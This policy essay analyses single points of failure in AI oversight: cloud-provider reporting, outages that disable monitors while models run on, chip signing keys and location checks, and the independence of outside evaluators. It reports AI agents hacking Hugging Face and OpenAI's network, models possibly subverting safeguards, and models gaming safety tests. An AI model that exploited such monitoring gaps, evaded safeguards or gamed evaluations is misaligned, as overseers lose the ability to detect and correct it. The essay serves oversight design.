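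Amazon's report on Fable 5 showed that a financial stake doesn't always keep a provider quiet, but that report came from testing the model. Nobody has yet seen whether a provider would report a large customer based on usage records. SpaceX, by contrast, has an incentive to report its customers, because it competes with them. It could learn from their records how fast they are expanding, and it might gain if a regulator stopped one of their training runs.

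Some developers train their models in their own company's data centres instead of using a separate provider. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies with enormous numbers of chips, and xAI's parent has its own data centres. Together these three accounted for about 52% of the computing power that the five leading developers used at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. The estimates are rough, and not all of this computing power was in-house, since Meta also rents some computers. Still, for roughly half of the frontier, a developer's own company would be responsible for reporting its suspicious training runs.

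Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use, so Google could not avoid them by saying it has no customer. They compare the problem to corporations running their own banks, and suggest direct inspections where necessary. The gap may widen if more AI developers own their computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* mentions reports that OpenAI and Anthropic want to do so, and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026.

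### When the cloud itself fails

Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, had a major outage in its Northern Virginia data centres on 20 October 2025. The fault was in the software that maintains the internet addresses of a widely used database service. Amazon ran several copies of this software to avoid a single point of failure, but the way the copies interacted caused the outage. One copy fell behind and applied an outdated set of addresses just as another was deleting old sets, which left the database with no address. Programs could not find it for nearly three hours, and problems spread to other services that relied on it. Amazon needed about 15 hours to restore everything. The AI search engine Perplexity went down, and its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, blamed the Amazon fault.

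Some monitoring would stop along with the models in an outage like this. If a developer runs a model and the filters that check its answers on the same machines, nobody can misuse the model while those machines are down. The main loss is the record of the last moments before the failure, which investigators may want later.

An outage is more dangerous if the monitoring fails while the model keeps running. According to Amazon, machines already running before the fault stayed healthy throughout, although customers had trouble starting new ones. A long training run or an agent could therefore have continued, while a monitor that stored its alerts in the affected database or had to start extra machines to read logs would have failed. Some customers also couldn't sign in for part of the night, so an engineer who noticed a problem might have had no remote way to stop it.

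Using several clouds does not remove the single point of failure if all the logs go to one of them. If a developer ran its models on three clouds but collected its alerts only at Amazon, an Amazon outage could prevent it from seeing what the models were doing on the other two. A cloud provider's own records and its ability to suspend accounts also depend on management software that can fail. If that software fails, staff can still cut power to a machine, provided they can identify the right one.

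A developer can reduce the risk by hosting its alert system and its models with different providers. It can also set long internal runs to pause when the monitor stops responding, though this will cause some needless pauses.

### Privacy and foreign clouds

Lawfare warned in 2024, while the department was taking comments on its proposed rule, that the checks could worry allies as well as adversaries. Foreign companies would have to identify themselves to American firms, on which many countries already depend heavily, and the US government would gain an unusual view of who was training advanced AI. Heim and colleagues share some of this concern, noting that in 2022 the government used a surveillance law to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. The government could make similar demands for records collected for AI safety.

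Proponents of cloud oversight argue that a scheme for frontier AI would affect only a few large companies and rely mainly on information that providers already hold. Providers could keep the details private and report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. For closer checks, proponents suggest confidential computing, which uses special hardware to let a customer prove one fact about its work without revealing the rest. A developer might prove that it had run a certain safety test, for example, but the technique was still largely unproven for this purpose in 2024.

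The reply works for the scheme that Heim and colleagues favour, but less well for the 2024 proposal, which covered foreign customers of every size. The think tank ITIF supported the rule's goal, but its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) argued that the proposed measures would be ineffective. A narrow scheme would also burden small cloud companies less. If compliance were so expensive that only Amazon, Microsoft and Google could afford it, the checks would concentrate the market further.

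Customers who dislike American checks may switch to foreign providers. In its comment on the rule, CSET noted that these providers are outside the bureau's jurisdiction and urged the bureau to agree on common requirements with allies. Egan and Heim rejected a complete ban on Chinese use of American clouds partly because it would push Chinese companies towards providers that the United States cannot monitor.

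Heim and colleagues suggest an international body modelled on the one that coordinates anti-money-laundering rules. They also raise the possibility of selling advanced chips only to countries that join the scheme. This restriction could hurt American chip makers, and it works only while the United States and its partners make the best chips.

The November 2026 rule relies on the same advantage. Because it applies to chips as well as to the companies that rent them out, it can cover a data centre in Malaysia with no American owner, but it can't cover a Chinese company that trains its models on Chinese chips.

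## Controls built into chips: one vendor and its signing keys

The November rule can reach American chips in a Malaysian data centre only if they are still there. Smugglers may have taken more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of CSET. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a customer, and any of them can divert it. Several proposals would therefore build part of the control into the chip.

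The mildest control would confirm a chip's location. A second would report how its owner uses it, such as how many other chips it works with, which could reveal a large training run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes a way to limit how many AI chips an owner can connect. The strongest control is licensing, in which a chip runs only while it holds a valid licence. The licence is a signed message that permits the chip to work until a certain date.

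Chip licensing could restrict even open-weight models, because every copy needs chips to run on. However, a licence covers the chip, not the model, so withdrawing it would also stop everything else running on that chip. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model, for example, could no longer use it if its chips' licences lapsed.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

The leading method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light, which is about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km from the landmark.

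Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the buyer has promised to keep the chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore and the mainland is farther still, so a 10-millisecond reply rules both out. A 30-millisecond reply would only place the chip within 3,000 km, a range that includes southern China, but the chip could still be in Kuala Lumpur on a slow connection. Officials should treat a slow reply as a reason to measure again or send an inspector.

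More landmarks narrow the area. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critique of the idea, cites CSET's figure of 39 to 500 servers for a worldwide network. The method is still accurate only to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so it cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. It also cannot show who is using a chip. It would not detect a Chinese company renting chips in Kuala Lumpur, so the customer checks in the November rule are still necessary.

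*Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise and two colleagues, CSET, 2026) compares signal delay with satellite positioning, inventory software and several kinds of inspection. Only signal delay and physical inspections met all its criteria for verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay did. The paper still recommends inspections as a supplement. They are a real backup because an inspector who counts chips in a rack does not rely on the chips' keys or the landmarks.

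### What the maker's key controls

Chip-level controls depend on firmware, the basic software that operates a chip's hardware. Makers protect firmware with digital signatures. The maker signs each version with a private key and builds the matching public key into every chip. When a chip starts up, it uses the public key to check the signature, and it does not run firmware that fails the check. This stops hackers from installing their own firmware, but it also means only the maker can change how the chip behaves.

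Location checks could reach many existing chips quickly. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, these chips already have the hardware to communicate, so Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update. According to the R Street Institute, CSET considered two alternatives. Ordinary software would be cheaper but less secure, while new hardware would be the most secure but would do nothing about chips already in use.

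A government that can compel Nvidia does not need to hold the signing key itself. In a letter like the one Anthropic received in June, the Commerce Department could demand that Nvidia issue firmware limiting chips customers have already bought, although it is unclear what law would permit this. Owners might take weeks to install such an update. Under a licensing scheme, the government could act faster because Nvidia would only have to stop renewing licences. Google, AMD and other makers sign firmware for their own chips, but their keys do not work on Nvidia's chips, so they cannot serve as a backup.

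If someone stole Nvidia's private key, they could sign firmware that its chips would accept as genuine. Regulators could then no longer trust the location reports, usage reports or licences of any chip that relied on that key. The thief might also be able to disable chips in other people's data centres. Nvidia could switch to a spare key if it had built one into the chips, but it would then have to update all of them and work out which were still trustworthy. Such a theft is plausible, since in 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ stole two expired Nvidia certificates for signing Windows software, and criminals used them to make malware look genuine.

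If the vendor lost the key, the chips would go on working under their existing rules, but nobody could fix a flaw in the firmware or change a rule. If the same key also signed licences, chips would wrongly stop one after another as their licences expired, without anyone having ordered it. Backup copies guard against losing the key, but each one increases the risk of theft.

Each chip's own key is another weak point. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying chips by their physical characteristics instead, and the method recognised up to 100% of them in small tests. The maker would still sign the firmware, so the controls would still depend on its signing keys.

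### Tracking in use and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already tracks some chips, though it does not license them. Its Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, uses server data and signal delay to assess whether chips are where they should be, and customers can show the results to US auditors. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain what would happen to a company that refused. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, while an estimated total of over 450,000 were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Only Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips support the signed reports.

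Nvidia designs the chips, signs their firmware, supplies the tracking software and visits customers to check on deliveries. It also earns money from every sale, so it has a reason not to check too closely. The company is creating the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to the chief executive and the board but will still work for Nvidia. The US authorities have at least one method that does not depend on Nvidia's honesty or its keys. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) relays a Reuters report that they hid tracking devices in selected shipments, sometimes inside the servers. However, hidden trackers can follow only a few shipments.

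Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) suggested that better detection of smuggling could justify more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year, instead of the original 180 days, to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The definition includes periodic audits at the customer's site as well as firmware and hardware features, so the department could carry out the Act without changing any chips.

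The March version also ordered the department to make companies report any failure to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. An amendment of 28 June, filed with the House Rules Committee (2026), says only that the department's rule "may include" this duty. If that wording survives, a company could keep a warning about its own customer to itself.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. This was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The final text had not appeared by 4 December.

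### The dispute over kill switches

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In a statement quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator cited no tests of its own but said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology".

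Nvidia denied this within days, under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch in a chip would be a single point of failure and would help hackers. He compared it to the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s that let the government hold a copy of the keys. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and the government abandoned the project. Reber rejected a comparison with phones that can be wiped remotely, because the owner chooses to use that feature and controls it.

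This is a strong argument against licensing but a weaker one against location checks, because a chip that only reports its location doesn't let anyone turn it off. Nvidia's signing key is also a single point of failure. A company that can rewrite its chips' firmware may be able to add a kill switch later, so customers depend on Nvidia continuing to refuse.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that it forbids kill switches. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that prevents the bill from being read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". But that clause does not necessarily forbid such mechanisms. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that the bill tells officials to study further mechanisms,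 which could include slowing chips down or disabling them. The March version lets the Commerce Secretary require "enhanced" mechanisms after such a study. An explicit ban would settle the matter better than the current clause.

R Street Institute also objects to the location checks themselves, arguing that they would open a network path into the part of the chip that protects customers' data, and so defeat its purpose. This seems overstated, since that part of the chip is already designed to send outsiders signed proof of what it is. Still, any new connection brings some risk, and a mistake in the firmware would reach every chip that installed it.

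The semiconductor industry's trade association has called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's plans for Fleet Intelligence make his account easy to believe.

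The commercial objection is harder to answer. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that buyers may turn to suppliers in countries such as France or Israel if they associate American chips with built-in enforcement. The United States would then lose some of the control over the chip supply that it was trying to strengthen.

### Sharing the key among five parties

One way to prevent capture is to ensure that nobody holds the whole key. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a design that James Petrie and colleagues published in 2025, could work this way. A separate processor would check the AI chip's activity against a set of rules, and a tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both the processor and the chip. Each update to the rules could require approval from several parties.

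A threshold signature implements k-of-n approval cryptographically. Under a 3-of-5 rule, five parties each hold a share of the private key, and any three can together produce a signature. The chip checks it against one public key, as it would check the maker's signature.

The arithmetic works because three points fix a parabola and two do not. Take 7 as the secret key and hide it in the formula 7 + 3x + 2x². The first party receives the value at x = 1, the second the value at x = 2, and so on:

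| Party | Share | Time to approve an urgent update |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | 12 | 2 hours |
| US agency | 21 | 1 day |
| European agency | 34 | 4 days |
| Japanese agency | 51 | 9 days |
| University laboratory | 72 | No answer |

The first three parties can recover the key as 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Any other three can do the same with different multipliers. Two parties learn nothing about the key, because every possible key has a parabola that fits their two shares. Real systems use very large numbers, and each party uses its share to make part of the signature, so the whole key never has to exist in one place.

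If the US government compelled the chip maker to cooperate, it would control two of the five shares, but it would need three to change the rules. A thief would also need three. If two parties lost their shares, the other three could still change the rules and issue new shares.

An update has to wait for the third-fastest party to sign, so the update in the table takes four days instead of the two hours the maker would need alone. That would be too slow for an incident like the one at Hugging Face, so this arrangement suits lasting rules better than emergency stops. Requiring all five signatures would block the update entirely, because the laboratory never answers.

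Any three parties can also block a change by withholding approval. If the laboratory stays silent and the European and Japanese agencies object, the maker and the US agency cannot approve a fix, even for a serious flaw. If chips keep running without a new approval, a deadlock can leave them running when they should be stopped, whereas chips that need regular renewals will shut down. A sensible compromise would let chips run under the old rules while the parties argue, and leave emergency stops to data centre operators.

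The five parties holding shares might not decide independently. If the laboratory were American too, one government might be able to compel three of them. All five might also sign whatever the maker sent them because none had the staff to examine it. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source, which would make inspection possible, but someone would still have to pay for the inspection. The parties would also need to test sample chips, because the maker could secretly build in a second key.

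## Outside evaluators: few bodies, admitted by those they assess

An AI developer's claims about its own models are weak evidence, as are a chip maker's claims about its own firmware. Outside evaluators are meant to provide stronger evidence, but few organisations can evaluate frontier models, and almost all of them need the developer's permission to see anything that is not public.

### The same few names

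METR, a US nonprofit that depends on donations, studies whether models can carry out long tasks alone and whether they could escape human control. Its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) told donors that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers, and also markets its own monitoring tool. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of models. Governments pay for two more evaluators, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, the testing body in the US Commerce Department.

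None of these bodies can compel developers to give them access. The private groups rely on agreements with developers, the UK institute is not backed by legislation, and CAISI gets access to new models through a voluntary process. The European Union's AI Office has legal powers over developers, but The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that METR gives it technical support.

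The same names recur in five sets of assessments from 2025 and 2026:

| Assessment | METR | Apollo Research | Others named |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models before release, reported in July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Pattern Labs, US and UK government institutes |
| Internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March 2026 | Yes | | |
| OpenAI's agents in the July 2026 incident | Yes | | Redwood Research |
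| Evaluators at Anthropic, October 2026 | Yes | | SecureBio, Accenture |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Transluce, Goodfire |

The first row comes from OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), and the second from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR appears in every row, though the table is not exhaustive, and it has also run a pilot with Amazon. A funding crisis at METR would therefore weaken outside checks on at least five developers at once.

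Open-weight models are an exception. METR has tested one from China, Kimi K2 Thinking, and could have done so without asking the developer. However, testing a model doesn't show an evaluator how the company trains or supervises it.

### Terms of access in 2026

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can cause serious harm inside the company first. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. For example, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol under 9 July 2026, the day OpenAI released the model to the public. By then, OpenAI's poorly monitored test agents, some of them running on GPT-5.6 Sol, were already back on the internet,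 which no test of the model alone could have revealed.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Its six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI named its four assessors a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The published terms differ a good deal:

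| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected evaluations; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR as colleagues | Freely with pre-approved staff; for others, Apollo must first involve OpenAI | Not mentioned |
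| Publication | No veto; Anthropic may redact narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

METR is also one of OpenAI's four assessors. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest trial-and-error training run and will set its own priorities there. Goodfire's role is less independent, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, although he welcomes the programme and thinks all four organisations are good choices.

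Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the organization's access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

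Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, and Apollo had no other evidence and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limits the conclusions. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but is not allowed to publish the results. This restriction covers a kind of model that has already caused trouble, since one of the models in the July incident was unreleased. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is a useful second reader but is part of OpenAI's own structure.

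The programme was in dispute within three weeks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale said the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding. OpenAI had announced that Apollo would assess, among other things, whether models had tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use, which Apollo cannot determine if Meinke's description is accurate.

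The public knows about this dispute because Apollo Research insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency" rights. Transluce has similar rights and will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. These rights give an evaluator some protection, since a developer that withholds evidence cannot easily present the result as a clean report, but they do not give the evaluator the missing evidence.

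### When the evidence stays secret

Anthropic's terms are the most generous of the three, but its use of redaction has varied. An agreement that predated the new arrangement let Anthropic veto publication of a review that METR published on 20 October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

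Two weeks later METR published a much more sensitive study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, rather than only the narrow categories it had announced in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that it could help other developers move faster.

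That is a respectable reason, because publishing methods for speeding up AI research could do more harm than publishing a report with little detail. But readers then have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. METR reduced the problem by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. A second evaluator with the same access could help more, by confirming that the hidden evidence supports the conclusions without revealing it to anyone else.

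METR's access did not stop it from publishing a conclusion that a developer would rather not see made public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

### Six days at OpenAI

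METR had worked under tighter conditions in the summer, when OpenAI asked it to investigate how the company's agents had behaved in the July incident. Two METR researchers took part, along with one from the AI safety group Redwood Research who was under contract to METR. They worked as one team and produced one report, so neither organisation independently checked the other's work.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how its team spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits of about two days each between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned only the first visit. It invited the team back to clarify how OpenAI had assembled the data, and then again to provide a more comprehensive set of transcripts, so the team had that set on site for only the last two days. According to The Decoder, METR had said in late July that a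 full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts the team read dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 July as the starting date. The scope excluded earlier incidents, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network, the company's investigation and its planned remedies. The team therefore had no mandate to examine why OpenAI's staff let testing continue after the warnings in May and June, arguably the most important question about oversight. It also did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or check that report's claims.

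METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Such help would be hard to avoid entirely, since only OpenAI can provide its unreleased models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work. METR says its report notes any redaction that was important to the conclusions.

METR acknowledges in a footnote that its researchers knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this influenced their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. But capture can start this way, without bribes or bad faith, because the evaluator depends on the developer for its next invitation.

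### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Evaluators also need employees willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The researchers replied publicly on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

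*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports conflicting accounts of why OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

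OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and an employee can wrongly believe a disclosure was harmless. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking openly. If a researcher whose duties include briefing METR can lose his job over how he briefs it, a cautious colleague will say less. The three researchers said their former colleagues were already afraid to speak.

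Written rules could reduce the damage. OpenAI's November terms at least let employees know who may speak to an assessor, but they require most people to go through the company first, which is unlikely to encourage candour. It would be better to let any employee speak to an embedded evaluator in confidence, and to restrict what the evaluator may publish instead. Anthropic's arrangement is closer to this.

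### A mission that one government can rewrite

Government evaluators depend on politicians rather than donors. CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its emphasis. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* describes this change as a shift towards standards and innovation, with evaluations concentrated on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks.

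Those risks are serious and easier to test than most, and the narrower focus may suit a small team. But the description leaves out loss of control, the danger that the July incident made most visible. The change did not require a vote in Congress. The paper also says that CAISI has no mandate to make developers report incidents, and that its innovation-first orientation would probably hinder any such duty. The UK institute still studies loss of control and can cover part of the gap, but British ministers have redirected it too, and a second institute adds protection only if the two governments don't cut the same work.

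CAISI's position inside the Commerce Department creates another difficulty. In the June dispute over Fable 5, the department cited CAISI to support its order, while Anthropic cited it to defend its own safeguards. Both could be right, because strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap. An evaluator that had to publish its own findings would be harder for either side to use.

### What an audit can establish

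Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want independent auditors to check developers' safety and security claims with deep access to confidential information, as financial auditors check company accounts. An audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, the security of models and data, and wider social harms such as addiction. It would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

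| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Draw conclusions mainly about one system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company more broadly | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
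| AAL-3 | Take fewer of the company's assumptions for granted and examine more of its systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

On this scale, METR's position at Anthropic looks close to the second level, while Transluce's pilot, in which OpenAI chooses much of the material, seems closer to the first. METR's summer investigation of OpenAI could not have reached the fourth level even if OpenAI was completely honest, because the team worked from data OpenAI had assembled. Even with tamper-evident logs, an auditor would need a way to find records the company had not handed over.

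Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire automatically when those no longer hold. They would keep periodic deep reviews for slow-changing matters, such as a company's management, and use automated monitoring between them.

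The paper also proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Without such a body, a lenient auditor might face no penalty for missing obvious problems, and customers would struggle to tell a rigorous audit from a superficial one.

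This body would itself be a single point of failure. The government could weaken audits by approving weaker standards, much as it changed CAISI's mission, and a body friendly to the industry could withdraw accreditation from auditors that companies dislike. But if the body closed for a few months, auditors would still hold their existing accreditation, so its failure would take time to do harm. The proposal seems worth the risk if auditors can appeal against losing accreditation. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among the paper's many authors, so some of those calling for more auditing would probably carry it out.

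### Auditors by 31 December

In September 2026 several developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know exactly what some of the audits must cover.

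Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These developers will then no longer be free to go without an auditor, as they are under the embedded pilots. But if findings age as fast as Brundage and colleagues say, a yearly audit could be out of date for most of the year.

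There are probably too few qualified people. One team the size of METR's at Anthropic for each of the six companies would require 36 people, and two independent teams for each would require 72. Those are large numbers for a field in which the same few nonprofits do most of the work. The evaluators would have to understand how models are trained, how models might behave deceptively in tests, and how a large company makes decisions. Most people with that knowledge could earn far more at the developers.

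Outside evaluators can be thinly staffed. In the July investigation, three people received more than a thousand very long transcripts, and METR says it had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Consulting firms such as Accenture can supply more staff, but they will need time to learn the subject, and those that also sell AI services will have to keep that business separate from their evaluation work.

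Evaluators also lack adequate methods, which more staff would not fix. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape control. A model can do well on a developer's safety tests because its training taught it to game them. Cotra has direct experience of this work as one of the METR researchers who investigated the July incident. By 31 December the six companies can probably sign contracts with auditors, who can check some plain facts, such as whether monitors cover every internal test, but will not be able to certify that a model is safe.

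### More evaluators or fewer

A single dominant evaluator has advantages. It can compare developers using the same methods, as METR did when it examined internal agents at four companies in early 2026. Its researchers learn from one assignment what to look for in the next. Each developer has to explain its systems only once, and fewer outsiders know its secrets.

An evaluator that works with several rival developers is an attractive target, because a single break-in could expose confidential information about all of them. METR (2026) reported two security incidents this year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and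 spent more on security. Adding evaluators would not remove this danger. Each would probably hold fewer secrets, but attackers would have more targets, some of them less well defended.

Having a single evaluator also concentrates the risk of capture. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and too many personal ties to the company. METR has ties to other AI companies too, and an accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It has also helped companies write safety policies, and one of its recent recruits came from OpenAI.

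Gyges is right that these evaluators lack authority over developers. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot send its examiners away. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce both end within months unless OpenAI agrees to continue them. METR's November review partly disagreed with Anthropic, which weakens the charge that METR is not meaningfully independent. The field is so small that banning anyone with friends at a developer would leave hardly any evaluators. Disclosure of such ties and a waiting period before people move between evaluators and developers are more realistic, and OpenAI's protocols include both in some form.

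More evaluators would give some protection against a captured or mistaken one, but only if they do not share its weaknesses. If the developer approves the staff, selects the data and sets the scope for four evaluators, all four may miss the same problem. Competition among evaluators can even make matters worse. Suppose five evaluators are equally competent but differ in strictness, and four of them would judge a certain safeguard inadequate. A developer that can choose its evaluator hires the fifth. If someone else chose at random, a strict evaluator would get the job four times out of five.

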